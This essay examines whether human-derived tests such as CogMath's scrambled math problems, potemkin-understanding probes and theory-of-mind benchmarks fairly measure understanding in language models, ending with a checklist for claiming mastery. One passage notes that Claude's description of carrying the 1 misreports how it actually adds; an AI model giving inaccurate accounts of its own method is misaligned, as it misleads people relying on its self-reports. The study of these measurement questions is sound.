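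The table gives an invented example with two of CogMath's questions, for solvers grouped by the share of ordinary problems they get right. In this example, people can restore 5% of the scrambled problems to a readable order, the stronger machines 60% and the weaker machines 40%. Solvers that restore a problem solve it as often as they solve ordinary problems. They fail the test when they give the original answer, and any other response passes.

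| Solvers | Pass with new numbers | Pass with scrambled words |
|---|---|---|
| People who solve 90% of ordinary problems | 85% | 95.5% |
| Machines that solve 90% | 85% | 46% |
| People who solve 60% | 55% | 97% |
| Machines that solve 60% | 55% | 76% |

The question with new numbers is invariant, but the scrambled question is not. Testers often model the expected result on a question as a straight line, α + λ × ability, where the slope λ, called the loading, shows how strongly the result depends on ability. For the scrambled question, the line is 1 − 0.05 × ability for people and 1.36 − 1 × ability for machines. A pass is therefore almost no evidence of a person's ability, and it suggests lower ability in a machine.

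Similar average scores don't show that a test measures the same thing in humans and models. Sühr and colleagues illustrate this with personality questionnaires, which often include pairs of opposite statements. Suppose a model rates its agreement with both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet" as 4 out of 5. The tester reverses the second score to 2, so the average is 3. Human averages in one reference sample ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model looks typical even though its answers contradict each other.

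To compare solvers of equal ability, the tester has to measure that ability with other questions, called anchors. If a machine has memorized the anchors, it will look more able than it is, and every other question will seem unfairly hard for it.

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) examines language models' results on MGSM, a set of grade-school math problems in several languages. After allowing for ability, an average of 48.3% of the questions were significantly easier or harder in another language than in English. The average shift was 1.14 logits (units of log-odds), enough to turn a 50% chance of success into 24% or 76%. If translation can change a question's difficulty this much for language models, a tester can't assume that questions work the same way for people and machines.

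Checking whether a criterion means the same for a machine would take many machine solvers, and it isn't obvious which ones count as separate. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many of them derive from a few original models. Treating them all as independent would overstate the sample size and how widely the results apply.

### Whether scrambled problems are unreadable

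CogMath shuffles the words within each clause of a problem and assumes that nobody can then solve it. In an example from Liu and colleagues, Ali has $21, and the next clause becomes "half of $100 him Leila her gave". A patient reader can turn this into "Leila gave him half of her $100" and work out that Ali now has $71, but CogMath scores that answer as a failure.

Other problems lose information when their words are shuffled. Once "Tom has 5 more apples than Sue" is shuffled, the reader can't tell whether Tom or Sue has more. Research on language tasks is also mixed. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) concludes that a text's words carry almost as much information without their order as with it, while *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022) finds that some tasks depend on word order far more than others.

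The best evidence that models can restore damaged text comes from a different kind of scrambling. *Unnatural Error Correction* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2023) shuffled the letters inside words and left the numerals alone. It measured damage by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to restore the original. Even when every word was scrambled, GPT-4 removed about 95% of the damage. The sentences came from news published between March and August 2023, so GPT-4 is unlikely to have memorized them.

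Cao and colleagues also tried multiple-choice mathematics problems:

| Model | Original questions | All words scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 66.9% | 64.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.8% | 29.9% |
| text-davinci-003 | 46.9% | 26.8% |

GPT-4 was much better than GPT-3.5 at coping with scrambled letters, but it did worse on CogMath's scrambled question. GPT-4 passed this test on 58.9% of MATH problems and 69.2% of GSM8K problems, compared with 66.6% and 74.1% for GPT-3.5. As with missing conditions, GPT-3.5 may have passed more often because it was worse at restoring the problems or at solving them.

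People can also read mildly scrambled text. According to Wang, Gu and colleagues in *Word Form Matters*, readers rely mainly on a word's shape and turn to the context when that isn't enough. Comprehension breaks down when the scrambling is extreme, as the University of Colorado Boulder's *Sramcbled wrods real reason you can still read jumbled text* (2026) explains. But *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation* reports that many models still perform notably well on text that is almost unreadable to people.

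Liu and colleagues were right to worry about memory, because a model could recognize "Ali", "Leila" and "$100" and repeat an answer it had seen. As with James's sprints, the tester can distinguish remembering from restoring the problem by changing a number, in this case before scrambling the text. If Ali starts with $34, a model that restores the problem will answer $84, and one that remembers the published answer will say $71.

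### Potemkin understanding

Even if every question on a test were fair to both people and machines, the test could contain only a few of the possible questions. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that a few are enough to test people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

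Suppose, for example, that people calculate the perimeter of a rectangle in only three ways: they double the sum of length and width, which is correct, or they just add the two, or they multiply them. For a 6 m by 3 m garden, these methods give 18, 9 and 18, so a right answer might come from multiplying. For a 6 m by 4 m garden, they give 20, 10 and 24, so this single question identifies the people who understand.

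A machine that used the correct rule for sides up to 10 m but multiplied for anything longer would also answer the same question correctly. No teacher would think to test for this mistake, because no pupil makes it.

Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every relevant piece of text as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is f\*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people can have. A keystone is a smallest possible set of questions S that satisfies this condition:

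For every f in F_h, if f(x) = f\*(x) for all x in S, then f = f\*.

A machine has "potemkin understanding" of a concept if it agrees with the correct interpretation, f\*, on every question in the keystone set S but not everywhere else. Mancoridis and colleagues show that human keystones are valid for machines if machines have the same set of possible interpretations as people. This condition is stricter than necessary, because a keystone is also valid if every machine misunderstanding produces at least one wrong answer in S.

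To look for potemkins, they asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. When a definition was correct, the researchers asked the model to use the concept in three ways:

- In classification, it said whether an example fitted the concept. The published failure rate is 0.55, but the researchers doubled the error rate so that guessing would score 1. The models were actually wrong about 28% of the time.
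- In generation, it produced an example that met certain constraints, and failed 40% of the time.
- In editing, it changed an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept, and again failed 40% of the time.

In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognized that they didn't. Mancoridis and colleagues call this combination "irreconcilable with any answer that a human would give".

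They offer no measurements of people to support that. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often memorize definitions they can't apply. Psychologists have also found that many people fail to use an idea they have just read about, as in the experiments with the general and the tumour. The reply still accepts the results as some evidence of a weakness, and guesses that people would fail less often than the models. However, it halves all three failure rates to undo the doubling, which applied only to the rate for classification.

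A correct definition is weak evidence of understanding even in people, as Mancoridis and colleagues partly concede. They therefore ran a further analysis in which a model also had to classify several examples correctly before getting credit for the concept. Models that met this stricter requirement did only modestly better on later questions, so the problem isn't just that the original test was too short.

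Researchers also tested whether models were consistent. A model produced an example or non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate conversation whether it was an example. GPT-4o disagreed with itself about 32% of the time, and o3-mini, a reasoning model, less than 2%. Because models differ this much, a rule about which mistakes "language models" make may be as unreliable as one based on human mistakes.

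A second, automatic test had models write new questions, answer them, and grade the answers. The models' grades differed from the expected ones about 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues double this rate to 0.62 and treat the result as a lower bound on misunderstanding. One of their examples shows why this is hard to interpret. Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, correctly answered that they are third cousins, and then rejected its own answer. Claude made a mistake, but a person who gets a family tree right and then doubts herself has not necessarily misunderstood what a cousin is.

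*CORE* (2025) describes a case in which GPT-4o could state the rational root theorem correctly but misapplied it. Under the theorem, if a polynomial has whole-number coefficients and a fraction in lowest terms is one of its roots, the numerator divides the constant term and the denominator divides the leading coefficient. For example, 3x − 2 has the root 2/3, and 2 divides −2 while 3 divides 3. GPT-4o gave the wrong judgment when a question swapped the numerator and denominator. The case came from questions that GPT-4o had failed, so it shows that this gap between stating and applying a theorem exists in mathematics, but not how common it is.

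### Failure despite ability, and success by another route

A few examples sometimes help a model use what it already knows. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could use what they knew about other people's beliefs. On one benchmark, a Llama model identified a character's mental state 99.4% of the time but answered only 27.5% of the questions that required applying this knowledge. The gap was much smaller on another benchmark, where adding examples raised a Qwen model's score on the harder questions from 38.0% to 66.5%. A few examples are unlikely to have taught the model that much about people, so at least some of its original failures probably had a cause other than missing knowledge.

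Psychologists distinguish competence, the knowledge behind an ability, from performance, the behaviour that others can observe. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) cites this usual formulation from a 2020 article by the psychologist Chaz Firestone. A student who cheats performs well without competence, and one who panics can perform badly despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers readily consider that a language model may perform well without competence, but tend to forget that it may also perform badly despite having it.

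They call this mistake auxiliary oversight, and describe three kinds of cause that it misses:

- The question may require an extra skill. Models often seem worse at grammar when asked which of two sentences is better than when researchers compare the probabilities the models assign to each sentence.
- The model may not have enough computation. One experimental model completed a sentence about glow sticks and jars wrongly after a few internal steps and correctly after more of them.
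- Two methods may interfere. Small networks trained on clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2, can learn a general method and still give wrong answers because memorized ones get in the way. A wrong answer from such a network doesn't show that the general method is missing.

Comparisons between people and machines can mislead when the two are tested under different conditions. In one study of complicated nested sentences, people beat language models, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback that the models had not. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples in the prompt, they did as well as people or better.

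It is harder to decide what counts as an extra skill. In one kind of puzzle, the solver sees ABC change to ABE and has to change MNO in the same way, giving MNQ. Models that did well on these puzzles did worse when researchers rearranged the alphabet. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the new version also requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without a programming tool.

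This reply is convincing only if the model succeeds once someone removes the supposed obstacle, for example by supplying the programming tool. Otherwise, a defender could blame almost any failure on some extra skill the task requires. What the tester wants to know also matters. A company that plans to use a model without such a tool will get the wrong answers whether or not the model is good at analogies.

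Millière and Rathkopf's other target is mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a solution shows real competence only if it works the way a human solution does. They argue that a model with a general algorithm for addition is competent at addition even if no person uses that algorithm. A giant table of memorized sums would not count, since it would fail on new ones. By this standard, Claude can competently add 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with its last digit, as long as the method works for other numbers too. Its description of carrying the 1 would misreport the method but would not count against its arithmetic.

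### What human criteria are good for

Some requirements in human tests make sense for any solver. If changing the order of a problem's sentences leaves its meaning clear, a solver should give the same answer. *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that every model tested failed at least 10% of the reordered problems whose originals it had solved, and GPT-3.5 failed more than 35%. Some of these failures may be ordinary inconsistency, but they matter to anyone relying on the answers, whatever that person thinks about machine understanding.

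Mistakes that people wouldn't make also matter because they can be harder to predict. If a pupil always forgets to double when calculating a perimeter, her teacher can predict which answers will be wrong and correct them all at once. The imaginary machine that switches rules at 10 m might make fewer mistakes overall, but its users wouldn't know where to look for them. They could trust it after checking twenty small gardens and then order far too much fence for a field. Human-like errors therefore have a practical advantage, though a machine with very few errors may still be the better choice.

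A more general defence is that our only detailed account of mathematical understanding comes from people, and language models learned from text that people wrote. Millière and Rathkopf accept that research has to begin there, provided that human abilities guide the search without becoming requirements and researchers revise their categories as they learn how models work. This seems right for explaining a model's abilities, but it makes testing difficult while those categories are still changing, because a model can never fail if the tester relaxes a human criterion every time the model doesn't meet it.

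### Whether results are enough

The opposite view is that a solver should be judged by its results alone. This is very persuasive for a formal proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis after a computer had checked every step, and the theorem is true even if the model that helped find it would fail an unrelated question. But the check covers only that proof and doesn't show how the model will do on the next problem.

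Results may also be all a developer needs to compare models. Sühr and colleagues discuss Moritz Hardt's argument that benchmarks have driven progress in machine learning by allowing any method that improves the score. When researchers rebuilt the test sets for two well-known image benchmarks, the models' scores changed but their ranking stayed much the same. Sühr and colleagues accept this use of benchmarks but add that rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data. A person and a language model have had very different training, so a ranking between them on one task may not carry over to another.

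In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but argue that solving problems is only "a tool and proxy" for the main goal of conceptual understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until students could learn them from a textbook. The signatories fear that a flood of machine solutions, often announced in a rush, will disrupt this process.

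The declaration's argument has the same form as the one about measurement. Solving a famous problem was good evidence of new insight because of how people solved such problems, but it may be weaker evidence when a machine solves one. The declaration doesn't establish that machine proofs contain fewer ideas, though, since a proof could contain many new ideas that nobody has yet extracted. It is mainly about whether people will come to understand the mathematics, which is a separate question from whether the machine does.

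In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that standards for understanding and proof have changed before. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Nguyen expects that it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI system produces. This is a fair answer to the objection that machine proofs are too hard to follow, but not to the worry that mathematicians will have neither the time nor the motivation to interpret them.

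### Checks before writing "mastered"

A tester who wants to report that a machine has mastered a problem should do the following:

1. Say what the word predicts. "It will solve other problems that need this method" is something others can check, whereas "it truly understands" is not.
2. Give each question to people and to a range of unrelated models, and compare solvers who do equally well on fresh ordinary problems. This takes more data than it may seem. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between pass rates of 95% and 85%, the tester needs about 140 solvers in each group. Repeated attempts by one model can't replace them, because they show only how that model behaves.
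3. Remove or rescore any question that favours weaker solvers, such as a scrambled problem that a strong model can restore.
4. Repeat the original problem several times, so as not to blame a variant for ordinary inconsistency.
5. After a failure, remove possible obstacles one at a time. The tester can allow more tokens, supply a calculator, add an example, or mention that some questions have no answer. People should get the same help where it makes sense for them.
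6. After a success, look for mistakes that no person would make. For the fence problem, this could mean trying very long gardens, unusual units and different layouts, and asking the model to judge examples it wrote itself.
7. Test whether the verdict predicts anything.

The last check is the most important, and the criterion should be able to fail it. A mastery score that rises with scores on other benchmarks is weak support, because all of them may simply reflect the model's size and amount of training. A better method is for the tester to take problems that a model solved in their original form and separate those it "mastered" from those on which it failed at least one variant. For each problem, the tester then writes a new one of about the same difficulty that requires the same method. If the model solves 95% of the new problems in the first group and 75% in the second, the extra questions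 have provided information that the original score did not. If it solves 90% in both groups, the tester has no reason to say that the model "mastered" a problem rather than that it answered correctly.
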